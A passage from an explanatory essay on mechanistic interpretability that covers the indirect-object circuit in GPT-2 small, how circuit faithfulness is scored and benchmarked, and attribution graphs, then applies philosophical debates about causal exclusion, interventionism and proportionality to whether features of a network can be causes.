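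Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. With five points, at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the average gradient is 0.8 and the estimated drop is 2.4. With enough points, the estimate approaches the correct value of 4. In real networks, the method can interpolate between the two inputs' initial representations or between the activations themselves. *MIB*, which uses five steps, notes that interpolating activations takes more computation because it repeats the work for every layer.

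### How Wang and colleagues found their circuit

They worked backwards from the output with path patching, using altered sentences with three unrelated names. Only a few late heads had a large direct effect on the logit difference. The three name movers raised it and took 59% of their information from "Mary" on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each would output if it took information only from a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the score of the names they took information from.

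The researchers next investigated why the name movers read from "Mary" and not from "John". How much a head reads from each earlier position depends on a comparison between that position's key and the current position's query. By patching the paths into the name movers' queries, the researchers traced the preference for "Mary" to the four heads from the patching experiment above, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject). Patching these paths made the name movers read more from the first "John". Tracing back another step, the researchers found heads that detect the repeated name.

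| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | at the second "John", detect the earlier one and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | do the same by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | carry this to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output |
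| Negative name mover | 2 | lower that name's score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. F(M) is the model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the average when they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit C.

- Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's 3.56.
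- Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For any set K of heads from the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K). The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09.
- Minimality requires every head to matter in some context. For each head, there should be a set K such that removing the head after K changes the score. Every head passed, but some changed it by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

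The large gaps under the completeness criterion mean that the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks, which faithfulness alone would not have revealed. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backups or negative name movers, and it came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did. Leaving out parts that lower the score can offset leaving out parts that raise it, so a circuit may match the model's average score while missing parts of both kinds.

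Knowing the mechanism did lead to a correct prediction. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. After a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, the model scored John, the wrong answer, above Mary 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

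### What the 87% depends on

Scoring a circuit requires deciding how to disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the indirect object circuit under different choices. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with means, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Scores were lower when Miller and colleagues used resampled values instead of means, or when they ablated the heads outside the circuit without regard to position. Scores were much higher when they replaced connections between components instead of whole outputs. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

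The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is taken. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. Scores also vary greatly between sentences. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. The circuit reproduces the model's average logit difference much better than its behaviour on individual sentences.

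Some of these choices have a right answer. If a circuit consists of connections, the test should ablate connections. Other choices change which circuit is correct, as Miller and colleagues show with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. It belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with identical information. Three automatic methods for finding circuits, all of which used resampling, seemed to make mistakes when compared with the circuit defined by zero ablation, but perfectly matched the one defined by resampling. A set of prompts alone therefore doesn't determine a correct circuit.

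### Causal scrubbing

A circuit is a list of parts, and it can score well even if the account of what each part does is wrong. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests that account. For each part, the researcher states which property of the input its activation is supposed to carry. The test then replaces that activation with its value on another, randomly chosen input that has the same property, and replaces the activations of the parts that feed into it by the same rule. Parts that supposedly don't matter get values from any input. If the account is right, the model should behave as before.

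Heimersheim and Nanda describe such a test for the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. It uses two prompts, one with "Nobel" and a random word, the other with a random word and "Peace". The neuron receives the "Nobel" signal through the head from the first prompt and the "Peace" signal directly from the second. The model should still output "Prize", even though neither prompt contains the full phrase.

Some of Wang and colleagues' experiments are single steps of this kind. They patched the S-inhibition heads from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two mentions of "John". The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, which supports the view that these heads don't carry absolute positions. The hypothesis that they carry only positional information would fail, because patching from sentences with the same positions but unrelated names lowered the difference to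 2.45.

The full test is often impractical because it treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. It also can't catch an account that is too inclusive. An account in which every part carries everything about the input will always pass, because the only permitted replacement is the original value.

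### Attribution graphs

Circuits of heads and MLPs do not show which features pass between these components. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a method for drawing the causes of a single output as a graph of features.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Substituting these reconstructions for the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For a particular prompt, they then freeze the attention proportions and the rescaling factors at their values in the original run. They also add an error node for each layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the reconstruction.

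With these adjustments, the total input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight of the connection from s to t

If feature s has an activation of 3 and the weight from s to t is 0.4, s contributes 1.2 to t's input. If the total input to t is 2.0, s supplied 60% of it. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph, and the researchers prune nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The sum is exact for this run, but it does not always predict the effect of an intervention. If t needs an input of at least 1.0 to be active, removing s leaves 0.8 and switches t off.

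An error node has edges going out but none coming in, so the graph shows how much the unexplained remainder contributed, but not what it represents or how the network computed it. The graph also doesn't explain the attention patterns, because it holds them fixed. In the indirect object task, much of the circuit makes the name movers read from "Mary" and not from "John". A graph with fixed attention could show information about Mary reaching the output, but not why the heads moved that information rather than information about John.

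The error nodes guarantee that the adjusted replacement model gives the same output as the original on the chosen prompt, so this match is not evidence for the graph. The replacement could reach the same activations by different steps from the original. The researchers therefore test the graph in the original model. They strengthen or suppress a feature by adding a multiple of its output directions to the activations, then check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts. A successful test supports the connections it involves, but can't show that the graph is complete.

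### Benchmark results

*MIB* compares methods for finding circuits on indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Each method ranks a model's components or connections. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, patches the rest with values from an altered input, and computes the faithfulness f(k) of the circuit that keeps a proportion k. A value of 0 matches the fully patched model and 1 matches the intact one. It then uses two summaries:

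CPR = the area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

CMD = the area between f(k) and 1

A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. CPR can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out parts that make the right answer less likely.

In the original 2025 results, attribution patching on connections with integrated gradients did best on average. Its CMD was 0.03 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking, and 0.22 for hard science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.74. Surprisingly, exact patching of each connection was not reliably better than these estimates. Its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where the gradient method had 0.02. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked a true connection above a false one only 28% of the time, compared with 71% and 81% for the two versions with integrated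 gradients. *MIB* suggests that exact patching was less accurate because it used fewer examples and tested connections one at a time.

Later entries improved on the scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging the rankings of four methods raised CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team did well on CMD by discarding connections that helped in some data samples and hurt in others. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) changed the rules for computing gradients and achieved the best CMD on three of the five Llama tasks and the second-best on the other two.

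The biggest jump came in September 2026 with *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which trains the ranking itself. At each step, the method picks a random circuit size, patches the lower-ranked parts, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's answer. It took first place on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A perfect copy of the model would score 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer more than five times as strongly as the model does. The method is good at finding parts that promote the answer, but its circuits are much less good as descriptions of the model. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for having no upper limit and for giving little weight to small circuits.

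Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the published Matryoshka circuits with those found by their own method, JuntaLearner, which scores sets of parts instead of single ones. It can also freeze later parts, as in the self-repair experiments. Freezing them in some of the trials raised the score of GPT-2's name movers from 0.14 under ordinary patching to 1.16, and lowered their backups' score from 0.74 to 0.60. Over twelve combinations of model and task, the sum of 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka, where perfect circuits would total 12.

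They also measured how much performance drops when the circuit itself is patched, and how much of that drop is specific to the task. The table gives averages over fifteen combinations of model and task, with extra weight on small circuits and no credit for exceeding the model.

| Ranking of attention heads | Faithfulness | Damage from removal | Damage specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
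| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Patching heads one at a time does almost as well as JuntaLearner here, even though it misses interactions between heads. Tuning JuntaLearner for each task raises its scores to 0.61, 0.67 and 0.54. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage is speed in large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 15 minutes, while exact patching took 97.

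Matryoshka's training patches everything outside the circuit, as tests of faithfulness do, while JuntaLearner's training patches the circuit itself, as tests of damage from removal do. Each method does best on the test that resembles its training. When parts are redundant, different circuits can score best on the two tests.

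## Whether a feature can be a cause when its activations already are

Researchers can only ablate or patch activations, but they often explain the result in terms of a feature. They may say, for example, that GPT-2 small answered "Mary" because it represented "John" as the repeated name. Philosophers have long argued about a similar claim, that someone raised an arm because they decided to. The decision consists in a brain state that seems to be enough to raise the arm, so it is unclear what the decision contributes.

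### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this puzzle into an argument that mental states cause nothing unless they are reducible to physical states. Let M be the decision, P the brain state that realises it, and E the movement of the arm. Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, summarises the argument, which has four premises:

1. Supervenience: M cannot change unless P changes.
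2. Distinctness: M is not the same thing as P, because other brain states could realise the same decision.
3. Closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. In this case, P is sufficient for E.
4. No systematic overdetermination: the effects of mental states do not, as a rule, have two separate sufficient causes.

If P is sufficient for E, and E does not have two separate sufficient causes, then M plays no causal role in producing E. Baumgartner's *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* quotes Kim's complaint that M would have to "ride piggyback" on the causal chain from P to E, and that supervenience alone does not make M a cause of E.

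Baumgartner points out that M and P can't both cause E in the way ordinary overdetermining causes do, because those act along independent paths and M supervenes on P. By contrast, when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks that break a bottle, Suzy could have thrown hers without Billy throwing his.

Closure is hardly controversial in a neural network, because the later layers can compute the logits from the residual stream after any layer alone, taken over all positions. Supervenience is equally secure for a feature defined as a readout of the activations. A defence of features as causes therefore has to question the distinctness of features from activations, the premise that rules out overdetermination, or the argument's idea of causation.

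### The same conclusion from interventions

Kim's argument does not specify what causation is. Many philosophers hoped that Woodward's account would show that there are higher-level causes, because it ties causation to manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* states the idea roughly as follows: if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should be a way of changing E. People influence what others do by changing their decisions, so decisions should count as causes.

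Woodward's 2003 book makes the idea precise with two definitions, which philosophers label M and IV. This section calls them definition (M) and definition (IV) to avoid confusion with the mental state M.

Definition (M) defines causation relative to a chosen set of variables, using the earlier test for a direct cause. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other variable in the set keeps its value. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while every variable off the chain keeps its value.

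Definition (IV) says what an intervention is. Something, I, can serve as an intervention on X with respect to Y if and only if:

1. I causes X.
2. I can override all the other causes of X.
3. I affects Y only through X.
4. I is not correlated with any cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

Patching an attention head normally meets all four conditions. The researcher sets the head's output, earlier layers no longer influence it, and the logits change only because that output has changed. Condition 4 would fail if the researcher patched the head only in sentences from one template, because the template could affect the logits by other routes.

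Baumgartner shows that a decision cannot meet these conditions:

1. If M causes E, there must be a possible intervention on M with respect to E.
2. That intervention must not be correlated with any cause of E that bypasses M.
3. P is a cause of E. Because supervenience is not causation, the route from P to E does not pass through M.
4. M cannot change unless P does, so anything that changes M is correlated with a change in P.
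5. Nothing can therefore count as an intervention on M with respect to E, so M does not cause E.

Definition (M) creates the same difficulty directly if P is in the set, because it requires P to keep its value while M changes. For a feature, this would mean setting the readout along (0.6, 0.8) to zero while keeping the activation at (3, 1). That is impossible, because the readout of (3, 1) along that direction is always 2.6.

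This argument assumes less than Kim's. It requires P to be a cause of E, but P need not be a sufficient cause, and there is no premise about overdetermination. Leaving P out of the chosen set doesn't avoid the conclusion, because condition 4 covers every cause of E, including those outside the set. Baumgartner does not accept the conclusion. He thinks science should settle whether higher-level causes exist, so he takes the argument to show that we must reject either Woodward's theory or the claim that M is irreducible to P.

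The argument also applies to wholes and their parts. Blanchard gives the example of a gun that kills someone. Whether the gun fires supervenes on the states of its particles, and those particles affect the victim's body. Nobody can change whether the gun fires while holding all its particles fixed, so by the same reasoning the firing did not cause the death. Similarly, a computer stores an activation as a pattern of electrical states, and different chips can store the same number differently. If the argument shows that features cause nothing, it should also show that activations cause nothing.

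Several philosophers have objected that Kim's argument would also rule out ordinary causes, though Kim denied that it generalises in this way. Blanchard observes that the generalisation makes the problem worse for Woodward's theory, since a theory of causation ought to allow that firing a gun can cause a death.

### Woodward's exemption for the supervenience base

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what one should hold fixed when testing a causal claim.

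One way to develop this reply is to restrict which variables may appear together. A set of variables satisfies independent fixability if interventions can produce every combination of the variables' possible values. The set {M, P, E} fails this requirement. So does any set containing both h and v·h, because h = (3, 1) and v·h = 0 are each possible but not together. If definition (M) applies only to sets that meet the requirement, we can't use it on {M, P, E} to show that M is idle.

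Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, points out that this blocks his argument without showing that M causes anything. The smaller set {M, E} passes, but condition 4 still applies to P. Restricting condition 4 to variables in the set would remove that obstacle but also let in spurious causes. A researcher who patched a head only in sentences from one template could leave the template out of the set, and any effect of the template would then look like an effect of the head.

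Woodward instead proposed to exempt the supervenience base. Baumgartner reconstructs the revised definitions, which he calls IV* and M*, as follows:

- IV*: an intervention on X may affect Y through X or through the states on which X supervenes, and may be correlated with causes of Y that act through those states. Other routes and correlations remain forbidden.
- M*: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some intervention of this kind on X would change Y while every other variable in the set keeps its value, apart from variables related to X or Y by supervenience.

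Both exemptions also cover variables related by definition. An intervention on a feature may now also change the activation, here from (3, 1) to (1.44, −1.08). If the logit difference changes as a result, the feature counts as a cause.

Woodward defends the exemption by appeal to scientific practice. Researchers testing whether a drug cures a disease don't try to vary the drug while holding its chemistry fixed, and they don't take the fact that they can't as evidence that the drug is useless. He also compares supervenience to definition, such as the definition of total cholesterol as the sum of two kinds.

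In *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, Baetu objects that exempting a confounder does not make a confounded experiment conclusive. The exemption also requires researchers to know in advance what supervenes on what. In Baetu's view, neuroscience experiments do not supply this knowledge, because they show that brain activity is causally relevant to psychological states, not that these states supervene on it. The second objection does not apply to readouts, since v·h supervenes on h as a matter of arithmetic.

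### A test that an idle state would pass

Baumgartner argues that the revised test, M*, cannot tell a real higher-level cause from an idle one. Suppose one theory holds that M and P both cause E, and a rival theory holds that only P does. Only an experiment that changed M while P stayed the same could distinguish the two theories, and supervenience makes that experiment impossible. Yet M* counts M as a cause whenever changing M and P together changes E, so it rules out the rival theory by definition, without any evidence against it.

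Woodward responds that if no possible experiment could distinguish the theories, they describe the same causal structure. Baumgartner replies that an arrow from M to E is then only a convention for drawing diagrams. We could just as well draw as few arrows as possible, which would leave that one out.

This is a serious loss for philosophers who believe decisions have causal powers of their own. It matters much less to an interpretability researcher who wants to know which changes to a network would change its answer, because both theories make the same predictions about that.

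M* also leaves higher-level states little independence. Suppose a feature after layer 5 affects everything later, including the logits, only through the activations after layer 6. If we hold those activations fixed, changing the feature does not change the logits. The feature is a direct cause of the activations after layer 6, but only an indirect cause of anything beyond them. Baumgartner considers this too little independence for philosophers who want mental states to have autonomous powers, but a feature that worked in any other way would be very strange.

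A more practical problem is that M* classifies some things as causes when they aren't. Blanchard imagines a court that convicts only if all three judges vote to convict. The first judge gets nervous whenever she votes to convict, even if she never learns the verdict. One way to change the verdict is to change her vote, which also changes whether she is nervous. Under M*, the verdict therefore counts as a cause of her nervousness, although only her vote causes it.

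Features can be misclassified in the same way. Suppose the logit difference depends only on the first entry of the activation. Moving from (3, 1) to (1.44, −1.08) sets the readout along (0.6, 0.8) to zero, but it also lowers the first entry. The logit difference therefore changes, and the readout qualifies as a cause under M*. Moving from (3, 1) to (3, −2.25) also sets the readout to zero but leaves the logit difference unchanged. One successful intervention on a feature can thus satisfy M* even if the output depends on something else in the activation. Blanchard notes that this verdict could be excluded by requiring proportionality, meaning that a cause must be neither more nor less specific than its effect needs, but he thinks this requirement would also exclude too many genuine causes.

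### Later answers

Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, first strengthen the exclusion argument. Their version doesn't assume closure, and it respects independent fixability because it never puts M and P in the same set. Suppose M causes E. If we replace M with P in the set, we can show that P causes E too. We can also show that whatever changes M causes a change in P. Any such cause therefore affects E through both M and P, so it isn't an intervention on M. This would prevent M from causing anything, including other mental states.

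They respond by weakening supervenience, so that a physical state makes some mental states more probable than others without settling which one occurs. In their example, M has two possible values and P has four. The probability that M has its first value is 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% for the four values of P respectively. An intervention could then conceivably change M while P keeps its second value, for example. If E also changes, M is a cause of E.

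If E is physical and can change without any change in P, then P is not sufficient for E, and closure fails. Gebharter and Sekatskaya suggest either accepting that closure fails or holding that mental states cause only other mental states. Either way, their solution cannot make a readout a cause, because an activation of (3, 1) gives a readout of 2.6 with probability 1.

Another answer, which Blanchard credits to Zhong, is easier to apply to features. It treats P as a yes-or-no variable for whether the actual realiser is present. M can still vary when the actual realiser is absent, because other states can realise M. If the actual activation is (3, 1), with a readout of 2.6, we could exclude it and compare (1, 2.5), which has the same readout, with (−0.56, 0.42), which has a readout of zero. A difference in output would show that changing the readout can matter even when the actual realiser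 is absent.

Blanchard objects that this test still changes M by changing its other possible realisers, which Woodward's original conditions forbid. The test also fails for the gun, because fixing the states of all its particles fixes whether it fires.

### The premises applied to features

Whether Kim's argument works against a feature depends on what we mean by "feature". A feature may be a particular readout in a particular model, or something identified by its meaning, such as "this name has occurred before", which different models realise differently.

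| Premise | A readout in one model | A feature identified by its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervenience | True by arithmetic | True only if the activations settle the meaning |
| Distinctness | False in the sense that matters, because v·h is a function of h | Plausible, because no one formula covers all models |
| Closure | True: activations and weights determine the logits | True for the same reason |
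| No overdetermination | Not needed, because the readout is not an additional cause | Needed if the meaning is supposed to be an additional cause |

Baumgartner himself accepts that reduction defeats the exclusion argument. In discussing Woodward's analogy, he also makes an allowance for defined variables. A defined quantity has its effects in virtue of the quantities that define it, so those quantities cannot confound a test of its effects. A readout is a defined quantity, and it can be a cause even though it has no causal powers beyond those of the activation.

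A readout is still not identical to the whole activation, since (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) both give 2.6. Woodward's original definitions, taken literally, would therefore still deny that it is a cause. But they would deny the same of the activation's entries. Let w = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 1) has a readout of 2.6 along v and 1.8 along w, and we can recover its entries from these readouts:

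first entry = 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 3

second entry = 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 1

The entries and readouts therefore supervene on each other, so we can't change an entry without changing at least one readout, or vice versa. If this prevented a variable from being a cause, no single entry or readout could cause anything. That is a good reason to accept Woodward's exemption for variables related by definition.

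The argument that the entries of an activation vector are the real causes, because they are the numbers the computer stores, is stronger inside an MLP than in the residual stream. Inside an MLP, each entry is the activation of one neuron and passes separately through a nonlinear function. Attention heads and neurons read the residual stream through weighted sums of its entries, so being stored gives the individual entries little special status there.

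The two readouts satisfy independent fixability if we use them as variables instead of the entries. Their directions are at right angles, so the usual method for changing a feature sets one readout without changing the other. But when there are more features than entries, we can't set all the readouts independently.

### A feature identified by its meaning

Some claims about features are more general than any claim about a particular direction. Suppose researchers find that many language models solve the indirect object task by representing which name is repeated. The models' activation vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, and even models of the same size will generally use different directions. No single definition in terms of activations fits the feature in all of these models, so it resembles a mental state that different brain states can realise.

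Kim's own solution was to define a mental state by its causal role and identify each instance of it with whatever plays that role in that case. The repeated-name feature's role might be to activate when a name appears a second time and make the name movers attend less to that name. In GPT-2 small, the feature would then be whichever readout plays this role, and it would have that readout's effects. A causal claim about the feature across many models would summarise separate causal claims about each model.

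This is a sensible way to understand most claims that models share a feature. But Baumgartner reports that the philosophers Shapiro and Sober reject Kim's solution because they think we should use experiments to determine which properties have causal powers, whether or not anyone can define those properties by their roles.

The exclusion argument does apply if someone claims that the meaning has an effect beyond the readout's. What a readout means may depend partly on what normally makes it high, just as the authorship of a painting depends on more than the arrangement of its molecules. Then the meaning doesn't supervene on the current activations, and we can at least imagine changing it separately. Suppose we retrain the earlier layers so that the same readout responds to capital letters instead of repeated names, without changing the later layers. Given the same activations, the later layers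 will still produce the same logits.

The meaning therefore makes no further difference to the output on a given run. It may still help explain why the later layers use the readout as they do, since training shaped them while the readout tracked repeated names. But that explanation is about how the network developed, so patching an activation in the trained network doesn't test it.

### Changing a whole and its parts together

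An intervention is fat-handed if it affects the outcome by a route that bypasses its target. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020) argue in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* that any intervention on a whole must be fat-handed with respect to its parts. Their example is an amplifier with two transistors, whose total gain is in principle the sum of the transistors' gains. Any intervention that changes the total gain must also change the gain of at least one transistor. It does so by a route that bypasses the total, because the total consists in the separate gains and does not cause them.

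The residual stream is also a sum, and we can describe it in two ways that give the same numbers. If we treat its formula as a definition, a head's output is part of the total and not a cause of it. If we instead describe the steps the chip carries out, the head's output can count as a cause, because the chip computes it before adding it to the total.

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour. If we can change the behaviour by intervening on the part, and change the part by intervening on the behaviour, then the part is constitutively relevant, meaning that its activity is part of what the behaviour consists in. If we can do neither, the part is irrelevant. In neuroscience, the test combines experiments that stimulate or inhibit a brain region with experiments that record the region's activity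 while someone performs a task.

The test should exclude side effects. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes Craver's example of blood flow in the brain, which increases while someone performs a task. Preventing the increase would not stop the person from performing the task, so Craver concludes that blood flow is not part of the mechanism.

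Craver required interventions as Woodward originally defined them, and those are impossible on a behaviour that supervenes on its parts. Baumgartner and colleagues consider allowing Woodward's exemption, but this makes the test circular. To know whether the exemption applies to a part, we would already have to know that the behaviour supervenes on it, which is what we wanted to find out.

This circularity does not arise for a readout v·h, because we know its definition. Changing the first entry of the activation h changes the readout, and moving h along v changes the first entry, so the entry is a constituent of the readout. An earlier attention head is instead a cause of the readout, because overwriting the head's output can change the readout, but overwriting the readout does not change the head's output.

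Researchers are trying to discover which parts are constituents of a behaviour. Baumgartner and colleagues propose looking for an intervention that changes the behaviour and a part at the same moment, while directly changing at most one part at each lower level. They assume that every change in the behaviour consists in a simultaneous change in some constituent at each of those levels. The part must then be a constituent, because otherwise a constituent at the same level would also have changed, and the intervention would have directly changed two parts. This avoids the circularity, but researchers must know that their intervention did not directly change anything else at the same level.

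### Whether an attention head is a cause or a constituent

In 2021 Craver and colleagues revised the account. They now treat a behaviour as a relation between an input and an output, and a constituent as something that lies causally between them. Baumgartner and Casini set out the evidence that the revised account considers sufficient. It translates easily into experiments on an attention head:

- With the input present, inhibiting the part alters or prevents the output. For a head, this is ablation.
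- Stimulating the part produces the output. For a head, this is patching in an activation that brings about the answer.
- When the input produces the output, the part is active. For a head, this is a matter of recording its activations on a normal run.
- The part's activity in these experiments is of the same kind and in overlapping ranges.

A part can fail the ablation test and still be a constituent. Craver and colleagues give the example of a kidney, whose removal may have no effect because the other compensates, as backup heads can. They also count the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the pedals' axle in place, as a constituent of cycling, although pedalling doesn't cause the bracket to do anything. A network's weights are similar, because they affect the output but the input does not change them. Baumgartner and Casini object that such things are not causally between the input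 and the output. If we count them anyway, it is hard to say why the bracket is a constituent but gravity is not.

Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case in which a part passes all the tests without ever carrying an influence from input to output. In a network, this part might be a head that responds to a repeated name only in questions but affects the answer only in statements. Researchers could see the head respond in one set of prompts and find that ablating and stimulating it change the output in another. To rule this out, they need to test, with the context held fixed, whether changing the input changes the output through the head when other routes are blocked. Path patching is better suited to this than ablation.

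They object more broadly that the revised account turns constitution into a kind of causation. Changing the behaviour would require changing which outputs follow from which inputs, and changing the input alone does not do that. For an attention head, this objection helps to separate two claims that are both expressed with the word "behaviour".

If the behaviour is the model's output, such as a logit difference that favours Mary, an S-inhibition head is one of its causes. The head's output comes before the logit difference and is a different quantity, and patching it is an ordinary intervention. The exclusion argument gives no particular reason to doubt this claim.

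If the behaviour is the whole process of getting from the sentence to the answer, the head's activity is one stage of that process and so doesn't cause it. Similarly, a circuit can cause the model to give Mary the higher logit, but it doesn't cause the model to carry out the task, because the circuit's activity is at least part of carrying out the task.

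## When the way a feature is realised makes a difference

Even if a feature can be a cause, it may have no definite effect, because the same change to it can be made in different ways. In the standard example, from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004), researchers find that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease, and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. But total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets change the two in different proportions, so trials of different diets give different results.

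The example is hypothetical and medically simplified, but some arithmetic brings out the problem. Suppose

risk = 2 × LDL − HDL

Raising total cholesterol by 10 raises the risk by 20 if the increase is all LDL, and lowers it by 10 if it is all HDL. If HDL rises twice as much as LDL, the risk stays the same. The effect of raising the total therefore depends on how much each kind rises. Spirtes and Scheines call setting the total an ambiguous manipulation, because it doesn't fix the levels of LDL and HDL, which are what affect the risk.

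Their own version uses probabilities:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In their imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, so about 48% get heart disease. Bringing everyone's total cholesterol to medium would cut that to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on the method. An observational study would instead find a rate of about 61% among people whose total is already medium, because more of them have high LDL than high HDL. A randomised trial of one drug would give a single clear answer, but its results wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on the total might do the opposite.

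In a second version, people with a medium total have a 30% risk of heart disease whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Setting the total to medium is still ambiguous, but its effect on heart disease is now determinate, though its effect on other things may not be. Another disease in the example depends only on HDL and affects 20% of people with low HDL and 90% of those with high HDL, so the risk of that disease for someone with a medium total still depends on which kind is high.

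### The same arithmetic in a network

Two entries of an activation, h1 and h2, can stand in for the two kinds of cholesterol, and a feature f = h1 + h2 for the total. The activation starts at (3, 1), so f is 4, and we want to raise f to 6. The table compares three ways of doing this in three networks that use the entries differently.

| Activation | f | Output = h1 + h2 | Output = 1.1h1 + 0.9h2 | Output = 2h1 − h2 |
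|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the start | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 5 |
| (5, 1) | 6 | 6 | 6.4 | 9 |
| (4, 2) | 6 | 6 | 6.2 | 6 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 3 |

In the first network, the output depends only on f, so every way of raising f by 2 has the same effect. In the second, the effect is 2, plus or minus 0.2. In the third, the output rises by 4, rises by 1 or falls by 2 depending on how f is raised, so the feature has no single effect.

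The usual recipe for setting a feature moves the activation along the feature's direction, which here means adding equal amounts to both entries. In the third network it would always find that the output rises by half as much as f, on every input and for changes of any size. That looks like a stable law, but it holds for only one way of changing f. The output can be rewritten as

2h1 − h2 = 0.5(h1 + h2) + 1.5(h1 − h2)

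and the recipe holds h1 − h2 fixed. A researcher who held h2 fixed instead would find that the output rises twice as fast as f, and one who held h1 fixed would find that it falls as fast as f rises.

The usual recipe makes the smallest change that gives f its new value, which is a possible reason to prefer it. However, which change is smallest depends on the scale of the entries. Suppose h2 is the activation of a neuron that turns negative numbers into zero. If we double the neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve the weights that read from it, the network's outputs stay the same. Yet the smallest change that raises f by 2 now raises the output by 2.8 instead of 1.

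### Red and scarlet

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking how specific a cause should be. Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who pecks at red things of any shade and at nothing else. When she pecks at a scarlet target, we could say that she does so because it is scarlet or because it is red. Yablo favours red, because scarlet is more specific than the effect requires. A cause is proportional to its effect if it is only as specific as the effect requires.

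*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* sets out Yablo's two-part definition of proportionality, using the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets, who pecks at a scarlet one. A cause must be enough for its effect, and red is enough because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target. A cause must also be required, meaning that no more general property would have been enough. Red is required because Sophie might have ignored a target that was brightly coloured but not red. Scarlet is not required, because another shade of red would have been enough.

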